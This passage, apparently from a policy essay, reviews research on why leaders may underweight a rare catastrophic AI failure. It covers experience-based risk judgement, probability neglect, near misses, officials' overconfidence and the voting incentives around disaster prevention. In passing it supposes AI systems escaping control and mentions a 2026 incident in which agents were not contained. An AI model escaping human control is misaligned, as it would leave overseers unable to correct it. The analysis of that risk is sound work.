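so most officials would finish a 20-year career without seeing it. They should learn very little from this. Suppose an official starts out thinking it equally likely that the annual risk is 1% or 0.1%. Twenty quiet years have an 82% chance if the true figure is 1%, and a 98% chance if it is 0.1%. Because these chances are so close, the official should lower the probability of the 1% figure only from 50% to about 45%. Anyone who feels certain after those 20 years that the danger is negligible has gone far beyond the evidence.

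Advanced AI has a much shorter history, and the danger probably changes as systems become more capable. Years without a catastrophe from weaker systems are therefore an even poorer guide to the risk from stronger ones.

Leaders can draw on written estimates from advisers as well as on experience, but the effect of reading a number may wear off. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and saw the result each time. At first they preferred the certain loss, as prospect theory predicts, but after fewer than five rounds they preferred the gamble. A finance minister who renews a safety budget each year is in a similar position, because the government pays every year and most years pass without a disaster.

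Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the difference with childhood vaccination. A parent may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine. The doctor knows the same figure but has also seen hundreds of children vaccinated without harm, so the two may disagree. In an AI programme, the engineers and managers resemble the doctor, and a legislator who reads about the danger in a briefing resembles the parent. If the comparison holds, the engineers and managers will tend to worry less than the legislator about a rare failure, even if they have nothing to gain from playing it down.

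### Is it only a sampling error?

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected that the students in the 2004 study may not have underweighted anything. They argued that people with small samples see rare events too seldom, so a student who never saw the loss of 32 had no reason to fear it (recounted in Barron and Ursino, 2013, *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*).

This affects which remedy would work. If Fox and Hadar are right, the official with 20 quiet years underestimates the probability of a failure, and better evidence could correct that. If people underweight rare events even when they have seen them at the right frequency, the problem is partly that they give the risk too little weight when they decide, and better estimates may change little.

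Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, tested both explanations with more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Sampling error was the largest cause. In 36% of the trials in which people decided when to stop sampling, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. But when the researchers looked only at people whose samples had closely matched the true odds, the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. The evidence on recency was weaker. Of 21 studies, ten found that recent outcomes counted for more, nine found no such effect, and two found that early outcomes counted for more.

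Across the experiments that Wulff and colleagues combined, choices made after reading the odds differed from choices made after sampling them by an average of 9.7 percentage points, much less than the 36 points in the problem with the loss of 32. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other was a gamble. When both were gambles, it nearly disappeared on one measure and shrank substantially on another.

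Deciding whether to pay for tests to avoid a possible disaster looks like a choice between a certain cost and a gamble, and the gap is largest for choices of this kind. But a leader may think that the delay from testing could let a rival win the race. Both options are then gambles, and these experiments give much less reason to expect the leader to underweight the chance of failure.

### Nothing or too much

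People can respond to the same small risk in opposite ways, and an average can hide this. In *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid their own money for insurance against a $4 loss, varying the probability of the loss from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. At 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents, some people bid nothing and others bid far more.

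In a second experiment, the researchers kept the probability at 1% and raised the loss to $40, which made the insurance worth 40 cents. The same split appeared, and 50 rounds of experience did not eliminate it.

If half of a group gives a 1% risk no weight and the other half gives it a weight of 8%, the average is 4%, though nobody gives it that weight. The average tells us little about a single head of government, who could belong to either half. The same leader may also ignore one danger and overweight another.

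Bids of zero fit an older idea that people ignore any probability below a personal threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) describes laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. A threshold would explain this, because the large losses could be unlikely enough for people to ignore, however harmful they would be. Another explanation in the paper, which traditional theory does not allow, is that each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before.

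People who feel losses in this way would rather risk a large loss than accept a small certain one, so they might refuse insurance even when they take the probability into account. The studies alone do not show whether people refuse for this reason or because they ignore probabilities below some threshold.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, show how a threshold below which people ignore risks could arise without any error of judgement. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, and a sensible person may decide it is not worth it. Suppose a leader thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk of AI failure is 2%, and that otherwise it is negligible. If an inquiry confirmed the 2%, she would spend 3 units on testing that brings a benefit of 5, for a net gain of 2. The inquiry is therefore worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units to her, and she should not order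 one that costs more.

This excuse works better for a household than for a government. If a unit is a billion dollars, 0.2 units is $200 million, and a good assessment would cost much less. The leader's attention is more likely to be the scarce resource, and Posner also described a threshold for attention. An adviser who has already done the work can reduce the time the leader needs to a few minutes.

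Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found the same split in an insurance experiment with very small probabilities and larger stakes. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability vague, fewer people refused to pay, and those who paid offered more. By itself, this suggests that uncertainty about AI failure should make leaders more cautious.

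What participants would pay to avoid a loss depended much more on how worried they felt than on how likely they thought the loss was. Raising a vague probability a thousandfold had almost no effect on what they would pay. The worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had a smaller gap between their probability estimates, a factor of about 170. If leaders respond as the participants did, persuading them to accept the higher estimate would change their spending less than making them worry would.

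### When a near miss looks like success

Some rare dangers produce near misses. A near miss shows that something can go wrong, so it could in principle correct the false sense of safety that people get from years without a disaster, but it can also make them feel safer.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied near misses, in which chance helps to prevent a failure. In their first study, participants including students and NASA employees and contractors rated a manager whose decisions had led to a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. They gave the manager credit for the lucky result, with ratings about as high after a near miss as after a success, and much higher than after a failure.

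Another experiment tested how near misses affect people's choices. Everyone saw data on past failures, and one group also read about near misses. That group felt the danger was lower and more often chose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate, and only the felt risk fell. An official could therefore state the correct probability after a near miss and still take more chances.

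People have some reason to trust a safeguard more after it works as intended, but they are mistaken to trust it more after it fails and luck prevents the harm. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) therefore define near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, and exclude last-minute rescues. By this definition, an engineer has a near miss if a dangerous AI agent happens to crash before it does any damage, but not if the engineer shuts it down in time.

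Their follow-up used settings such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more willing to protect themselves.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 allows both interpretations. These experiments give some reason to expect that an official who focuses on the lack of a catastrophe will become more relaxed, while one who focuses on the failure to contain the agents will become more careful, even if they agree on the facts.

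### Probability neglect

People can also react strongly to a danger while paying almost no attention to its probability, which the American law professor Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. In his account, a frightening outcome draws people's attention to how bad it would be and away from how unlikely it is. They usually overreact as a result, demanding more protection against a vivid harm than its probability justifies.

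In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible penalty in an imaginary experiment. When the penalty was losing $20, the median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. When it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The amount people would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half when the shock became 99 times as likely.

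Sunstein found something similar with a more realistic danger, cancer from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer vividly, the amount people said they would pay to remove the risk hardly changed, even if the risk was ten times higher. These payments were hypothetical, but Schade and colleagues' finding about worry was similar, with large sums at stake.

Knowing that a risk is small does not necessarily remove the fear of it. Sunstein took a flight about a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He correctly thought the danger was very low, but he had a miserable night beforehand and was uncomfortable on board.

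*Determinants of Probability Neglect and Risk Attitudes for Disaster Risk*, an experiment on flood insurance among homeowners, uses "probability neglect" more broadly than Sunstein does, applying it to people who treat a small probability as zero. Terrified people will pay a lot for protection whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 10%, and people who dismiss the danger will pay nothing in either case, so both groups respond too little to changes in the probability. Sunstein's evidence is mostly about terrified people, so it cannot by itself explain why a government would ignore AI failure.

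### The one percent doctrine

A famous example of a government inflating a small probability comes from the United States after the September 11 attacks. In November 2001, intelligence officials briefed Vice-President Dick Cheney on a report that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney said that even if there was only a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

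Prospect theory cannot explain a rule like this. Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4%, while Cheney's rule gives it 100%. In the units of the testing example, a 1% chance of losing 500 has an expected loss of 5. Treating the loss as certain would justify spending almost 500 to prevent it.

If a nuclear bomb in a city would kill 200,000 people, a 1% chance of one amounts to 2,000 expected deaths, about two-thirds of the number killed on September 11. That expected loss would still have justified a strong response. But a government would also have to consider the expense of the response and the new dangers it might create, and treating 1% as certainty makes almost any expense or danger look acceptable.

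Suskind argues that the doctrine shaped American policy well beyond this one report, including the decision to invade Iraq, where inspectors later found no active nuclear weapons programme. His book shows that a senior leader could hear a very small probability and decide to act as if it were close to 1. It does not prove that giving a small risk too much weight caused the war, because the invasion had other motives and the book is one journalist's account, based largely on interviews.

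Cheney's doctrine is also hard to apply consistently. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2%, even if AI progress is slow. That figure covers more than AI failure and a much longer period than Cheney had in mind, but a government that treated every 1% chance of catastrophe as certain would have to respond to it too. It would also have to treat a 1% chance of disastrous defeat in an AI race as certain, and the two responses might conflict.

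### An enemy, a precedent and a vivid image

A nuclear attack by al-Qaeda had several features that raise concern and that a failure in a country's own AI programme mostly lacks.

| Feature | Nuclear terrorism in late 2001 | Failure of a country's own AI |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy | A group that had just killed almost 3,000 people | No hostile group; the country's own staff or contractors built the system |
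| A precedent | The September 11 attacks, and the atomic bombs of 1945 | Smaller incidents, but no catastrophe |
| A vivid image | A mushroom cloud over an American city | Robots from films, or a loss of control that nobody can see at first |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of frightening images. When Rottenstreich and Hsee changed only the kind of penalty, people were much less sensitive to its probability if the penalty was frightening. There are plenty of frightening images of AI too, but many come from science fiction and may make the danger seem less real to a minister who wants to be taken seriously.

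The importance of a precedent fits Wiener's unavailability heuristic and the experiments on experience. But a lack of experience can't explain neglect by itself. Cheney wanted to treat a 1% chance of terrorists exploding a nuclear bomb as certain, even though nobody had ever seen that happen. The September 11 attacks may have served as a precedent because they had shown what the same enemy was willing to do.

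Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser suggest that people overreact to environmental dangers partly because someone else has usually imposed them, which makes people indignant. An accident in a national AI programme would also be imposed on the public, but a leader who backed the programme would be less likely to feel indignant, having helped to impose it.

Trout (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025) expects psychological biases to be strongest for catastrophic accidents, and identifies overconfidence and reliance on easily remembered cases as problems in the AI industry. This is consistent with the contrast between ignored and exaggerated risks, but it concerns companies rather than national decision-makers, and Trout works for a firm that insures AI risks.

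Applying these features to national leaders is an inference. None of the experiments compared a hostile attack with an AI accident, and most used students or members of the public, who may choose differently from politicians and officials. The enemy, the precedent and the image were all present in 2001, so we cannot tell from that case which mattered most. Cheney also had a separate reason to overreact, since the public would hardly have forgiven his government for a second attack.

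The inference may explain why a leader might apply the double standard described earlier, dismissing AI failure as speculation while treating defeat by China as a known danger. A leader can name a rival state as an enemy, point to earlier arms races as precedents, and easily picture a hostile army with better weapons. If these features drive the leader's concern, a single AI accident with visible victims should sharply raise concern about AI, even if experts' estimates of the probability of failure stay the same. A forecast that doubled that probability without any such accident should have much less effect.

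## Do politicians and security officials judge risk better than the public?

The few studies that tested politicians and officials directly found that they make much the same errors as the students and members of the public in most experiments, even though they have advisers and more to lose from a mistake. None of these studies set out to measure how politicians and officials judge a 1% chance of catastrophe.

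### Sure, and often wrong

For the largest study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 assessments of uncertainty from 1,894 national security officials. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and about three-quarters were serving military officers. All were studying at one of four institutions that train senior officers and civilian officials, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. The institutions ran the survey as part of their courses between 2015 and 2023, and more than 90% of students in most classes took part, so the results don't just reflect the views of students who were keen to volunteer.

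In each survey, the officials estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned current facts, so Friedman could score the answers immediately and tell the officials about their own biases. About 2,500 of the answers were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

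People with well-calibrated judgement are right nine times out of ten when they are 90% sure. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time, and when they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. Some officials answered in words instead of numbers, and the statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

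For comparison, 775 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, took the same survey as one class at the National War College. The table also includes the Good Judgment Project, which recruited members of the public to forecast world events. Its forecasters answered different questions, so their results are less directly comparable.

| Stated chance | True, for security officials | True, for Mechanical Turk respondents | True, for Good Judgment Project forecasters |
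|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% chance to a true statement scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, but if the statement is false the score is 0.9² = 0.81. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. An official who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time scores, on average,

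0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 0.354

and would have scored about 0.245 by saying 57%.

The officials' average score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. They knew something about the subjects, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence reduced their accuracy about as much as their knowledge improved it.

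### A two-minute briefing

Friedman also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. A random group of 689 officials first spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. This group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read this. The improvement is about a quarter of the typical spread between officials' scores.

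But the officials' score of 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution, which moved answers towards 50%, so the briefing did little to help them tell true statements from false ones. Each official took only one survey, and the effect may have worn off quickly.

The same correction could mislead someone judging a rare catastrophe. Friedman advises officials who think an outcome is unlikely to consider its chance closer to 40% than 10%. That makes sense for statements like those in his surveys, where the ones officials thought unlikely were often true. If a leader raised a well-founded 2% risk of AI failure to 40%, testing that halved the risk would seem worth 100 units instead of 5. Friedman's results don't support such a change. Officials would need feedback on very small risks in particular, and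 catastrophes are too rare to provide it.

### Believing whatever the question suggests

It is not clear that officials would underestimate the chance of AI failure, even though their 10% estimates were too low on average. In another of Friedman's experiments, some officials estimated the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to two such opposite questions should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110% on average, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them.

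Officials therefore tend to overestimate the probability of whatever statement they are considering. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives. He suggests it arises because people find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false, or because they tend to agree with what they are asked.

If the same bias affects judgements about AI, the wording of a question could change which way officials err. Officials asked whether a system will stay under control may overestimate its safety, while those asked whether it will escape may overestimate the danger. Limiting a programme review to whether the system is ready to deploy would encourage officials to overestimate its safety.

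The bias can also inflate threats. In 2002, American intelligence analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks that focusing on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made this mistake more likely. He recommends that analysts weigh several possibilities together. An official could divide 100% among the possible results of an AI programme, including loss of control, so that more confidence in one result would mean less in the rest.

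Friedman's surveys measured quick intuitions, and slower work by professional analysts may be better. He cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes's study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts about the Middle East, which found that the forecasts were not confident enough. Nicholas Miller examined 199 American intelligence judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons and found that they were overconfident at first but improved over time. These forecasts are closer than Friedman's survey answers to what a minister would read in a briefing.

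Friedman replies that leaders often act on intuition anyway. Senior members of the George W. Bush administration, for example, made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. A minister could likewise ignore an agency's careful estimate of the risk of AI failure and follow a hunch instead. The surveys also measured only what respondents believed, not how much weight they gave those beliefs when making decisions.

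### Legislators' choices

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision problems to sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their choices with those of ordinary citizens. They concluded that politicians are at least as prone to common errors as citizens are. The figures in their *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* support this conclusion more strongly for some errors than for others.

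One problem offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with people's lives. When the researchers described the results as gains, 41% of the politicians gambled, but when they described the same results as losses, 80% did. Among citizens the figures were 36% and 71%. Politicians were about as easily swayed by wording as citizens. The usual form of this problem uses odds of one in three and two in three, so the result is weak evidence of how politicians would treat a 2% risk.

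In another problem, a government had invested $500 million in loans to small businesses and recovered less than it expected. When the department in charge asked for another $100 million, 84% of politicians agreed to the request, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues take this as evidence that politicians are more likely than citizens to keep spending on a project because they have already spent so much.

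The result may instead show how readily politicians trust a department's forecast. The department predicted that the extra money would recover the whole shortfall and also pay for itself, so anyone who believed the forecast had a good reason to agree. Politicians were also no more willing to continue when the shortfall was $200 million (81% agreed) than when it was $50 million (86%). Trusting forecasts this readily would be a serious weakness in a leader who oversees an AI programme, because a promise that the next stage will fix a safety problem could be enough to secure more funding.

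Sheffer and colleagues also found that politicians favoured whichever economic plan the researchers presented as current policy. Politicians did so 67% of the time, compared with 64% for citizens, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Waiting for a benefit

A government usually pays for safety long before it could benefit, so legislators' patience matters too. The researchers asked politicians and citizens to choose between a guaranteed $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum after two years. On average, politicians agreed to wait once the later sum reached about $14.31 million, and citizens once it reached $14.63 million.

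The delay between the two options is a year and a half, so the politicians' figure implies a discount rate of

(14.31 / 10)^(1/1.5) − 1 ≈ 0.27

or about 27% a year, compared with about 29% for citizens. These rates are probably a little high, because the later sum rose in steps and some people might have settled for an amount between two steps.

A leader who discounted safety at 27% a year would undervalue testing even if they estimated the risk accurately. If the 5 units of benefit came five years later, the leader would value them at only about 1.5 units today, half the price of the testing. But people might be less patient about a community centre they could be using in the meantime than about preventing a disaster.

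These averages are nearly the same, although the paper's abstract calls politicians' time preferences "distinct". Politicians answered more consistently than citizens. The researchers excluded about 30% of the politicians and half of the citizens for giving contradictory answers, such as being willing to wait for $12 million but not for $14 million. Politicians demanded slightly more to wait when an upcoming election was mentioned, $14.65 million instead of $14.00 million, but this difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that politicians are naturally more short-sighted than voters, though their jobs may still reward short-sighted choices.

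### The size of the problem

A survey of 211 local politicians in the Netherlands tested whether their concern rises with the size of a problem. One group considered 23 people causing a nuisance in their municipality, and another considered 53. The two groups rated the problem almost equally important, at 4.88 and 4.75 on a six-point scale, and allocated similar budgets to it.

Psychologists call this scope neglect, and it resembles the mass numbing that Wiener describes. If a leader treated a loss of 500 units as only 23/53 as large, or about 217 units, the testing would seem worth about 2.2 units, less than its price of 3.

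But the experiment can't show whether the politicians budgeted too little for the larger group or too much for the smaller one. When the researchers asked them directly, the politicians thought the budget should reflect the number of people. Each had seen only one number when setting a budget, so comparing problems side by side might reduce the error. For example, an official could present the possible harm from AI failure next to that from a flood or an epidemic.

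The survey also tested whether politicians judge a specific, familiar danger to be more likely than a general one that includes it. On average, they thought an earthquake in the province of Groningen was more likely than a natural disaster anywhere in the eastern half of the country, which includes Groningen. But they correctly thought their municipality was more likely to be in the headlines for any reason than because of a terrorist attack. Only about a fifth of the politicians invited took part, and they dealt with local problems. The study gives some reason to expect national leaders to make similar errors, but it does not measure how large those errors would be for AI failure.

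### Have lawmakers considered AI failure?

All these experiments made people consider a problem before they answered, so they can't detect inattention.

The most detailed evidence comes from García Martínez (2025), who works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes her meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She judged that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that most had done little more than use a chatbot for simple tasks. Members of Parliament usually had three to five staff, who often worked mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords had no staff.

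She first approached parliamentarians who already had an interest in AI and later wrote to others, some of whom agreed to meet, so the sample was not random. If those who agreed were more interested than their colleagues, Parliament as a whole may have known even less. But the 80–85% figure is her own impression, and as a campaigner she has a reason to think that lawmakers need briefing.

About one in three of the lawmakers she met then publicly supported a statement that acknowledged concern about extinction from AI and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Staff and members had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". This is some evidence that inattention was an obstacle, since many lawmakers took a position once someone raised the subject. It doesn't show that they believed extinction was likely, or that they would accept sacrifices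 to prevent it.

The objections she heard suggest other obstacles. One staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", which implies that they thought AI could do little. A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others doubted that governments could manage AI when they could not even remove videos of suicides from the internet. Someone with that doubt might accept that the danger is large and still see no point in paying for safeguards.

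Attention has grown since then. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the campaign by February 2026. Support spread more easily after the first 40 or 50, because supporters introduced their colleagues and members found it easier to join people they trusted. The later signatures are therefore weaker evidence that lawmakers judged the risk independently. In July, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that politicians in London increasingly thought it should be. ControlAI (2026) had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March, but still said that most decision-makers were uninformed.

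The head of a think tank that also campaigns for AI safety reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 essay on political will. The author estimated that a large majority of the people who organise AI summits, or who work on AI at bodies such as the United Nations and the European Commission, have never had a conversation about catastrophic AI risk. This estimate is based on the author's own meetings, which, like ControlAI's, were not a random sample. The author also counted 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities.

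Public silence is also poor evidence that people haven't considered the danger. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7% raised concerns about losing control, and fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or something similar. But the essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation in which about ten organisations named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. Most of them had signed an earlier appeal for limits on dangerous AI. If campaigners hide their worries to seem respectable, politicians may do the same. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thinks many officials abroad have heard and rejected the arguments about very powerful AI, rather than overlooked them.

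The two campaigners disagree about how much one conversation can achieve. The essay cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes only slightly, and predicts that a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff would achieve almost nothing. García Martínez's one-in-three figure looks far more hopeful, but supporting a statement commits a lawmaker to much less than funding safety or delaying a national programme. A vote on binding rules would be a harder test. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. But bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains.

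## What does a leader gain by preventing a disaster that may never come?

A leader who correctly estimates the risk of AI failure and gives it full weight may still gain little from preventing a failure. Most of the benefit may come after the leader has left office. If a failure happens sooner, so many people will have contributed to it that voters and investigators may struggle to decide whom to blame. Short political horizons and diffuse accountability both reduce the share of the loss that a leader expects to bear.

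### Protecting the next government

Suppose the chance of AI failure is 1% a year and stays the same. The chance of at least one failure in n years is

1 − 0.99^n

which comes to 3.9% for a four-year term, as in Posner's example, and 26% for thirty years.

Suppose a safeguard permanently halves the annual risk, and its whole cost falls in the first year. A failure would again cost 500 units. The last column of the table shows what the safeguard is worth to a leader who counts only failures during his time in office.

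| Years in office | Chance of failure without the safeguard | Chance with it | Worth to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 10 units |
| 8 | 7.7% | 3.9% | 19 units |
| 20 | 18.2% | 9.5% | 43 units |
| 30 | 26.0% | 14.0% | 60 units |

Over thirty years the safeguard is worth 60 units to the country. A leader who expects to serve four years counts only 10 of them, because the rest go to successors, and so would refuse to pay 20 for the safeguard.

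Voters could correct this by rewarding a president at the next election for protection that will last thirty years. The best evidence on whether they do comes from natural disasters.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage in more than 3,000 counties. Relief meant payments made after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, and preparedness meant spending beforehand, such as flood control and earthquake planning.

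Counties differ in ways that affect how they vote, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself across elections and removed nationwide swings. They estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with relief and preparedness spending in the three years before an election, controlling for disaster damage and the party's previous result in the county.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Federal spending also favored relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

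Yet preparedness appeared to be excellent value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that increasing it by 1% over two election cycles, at a cost of about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. The protection lasts longer than one cycle, but they assumed that it decays by 6% a year and that later savings are worth 4% less for each year of waiting. Over four years these rates compound to factors of 1.26 and 1.17, and adding up the savings from all future cycles gives

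7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15.5

which they report as about $15.

The standard error of this estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27, even before any doubt about the rates of interest and decay. The estimate is also an average, so the next dollar would save less if agencies paid for the most urgent projects first. Even the bottom of that range would justify more spending, but none of the measured savings would come before a president's next election, because the estimate includes only damage in later election cycles.

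Healy and Malhotra found little evidence that voters fail to reward preparedness because they are impatient. Relief won about as many votes when they looked only at the year before the election as when they looked at three years. Voters also gave no credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem wasn't just confusion over which president was responsible. But these tests concern when the government spent the money, and voters could still be impatient about the benefits. A flood wall finished in an election year may prevent no damage for decades.

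Disaster relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, and not when it paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris. Voters may have ignored preparedness spending for the same reason, since only 0.4% of it went to individuals. Testing an AI system would also protect everyone without giving money directly to individuals.

### What people want when someone asks them

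Voting records can't show what people would reward if they knew about it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), published in the *Journal of Politics* in April 2026, reports surveys that asked people directly. They covered 2,932 American adults in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to prioritize disaster prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. The 2023 respondents also strongly preferred prevention.

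The researchers then described a state governor running for re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or on relief. In others the governor had declined to. Spending more on prevention raised support for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

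People may be more generous in a survey than in a polling booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven disaster-preparedness proposals that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990, including one for $800 million of flood protection in Texas. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all proposals that legislatures put to voters in that period. Eleven is too few to show that prevention is especially popular, but voters do not always reject it when asked to pay for it.

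Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, although the federal government had spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. Respondents who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more on average. People who had lived through disasters gave no more than anyone else. The most patient respondents gave only about $2 million more than the least patient, so impatience seems too weak to explain why the government spends so little on preparedness.

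Bechtel and Mannino described a river that floods about once in ten years and a $2 million dam that would prevent $20 million of damage. More than 30% of respondents opposed the dam or had no preference.

Politicians may not know how much voters support disaster preparedness. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public and found that the public cared equally about preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief. Legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to pay for relief than for preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's summary of the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

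### Why both findings can be true

Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had done, whereas Healy and Malhotra studied real voters, few of whom can have known what their president had spent on preparedness. That spending came to about $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election. Voters can reward prevention only if they hear about it, and journalists report rescues and relief payments more readily than the repair of a flood wall.

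One of Healy and Malhotra's results fits this explanation badly. Larger preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones, though they should be easier to notice. But an expensive project can still be obscure, and Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage. They also describe Project Impact, a programme in the late 1990s through which the US disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of up to $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. The change in the Democratic vote between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% higher in participating counties than elsewhere. The president was a Democrat, so his party may have gained from prevention that people could see, though the counties may have differed in other ways.

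Airport security after the September 11 attacks is another exception. Every passenger sees it, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that governments may even spend too much on it.

The surveys probably overstate what voters would reward in practice. Nobody had to pay the higher taxes, the governor's programme had no stated price, and the samples weren't random. Still, a leader who assumes that prevention never wins votes is probably wrong. Such a leader would be misjudging voters rather than AI, and evidence could correct that. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Nicholas Short advises officials to expect little backlash if they explain what the spending is for, avoid waste, and have support from both parties.

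Those conditions are harder to meet for AI. Most people understand floods and dams, but very few could tell useful alignment research from a subsidy to AI companies. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) examines why democracies struggle to pay now for protection later. One suggestion in this field is that voters fear politicians will misuse the money. Gilens and colleagues' respondents didn't find that a compelling reason to prefer relief, but they were thinking of storms and epidemics, and none of these studies examined a disaster that has never happened.

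### When the danger is close

The calculation at the start assumed that the risk stays constant for thirty years. If nearly all of it falls within the next four, a leader who has just taken office will still be in office for nearly all the benefit of reducing it, so short horizons can't explain a failure to act. Anyone who shares Marcus Williams's reported fear of extinction within three years has a selfish reason to act at once.

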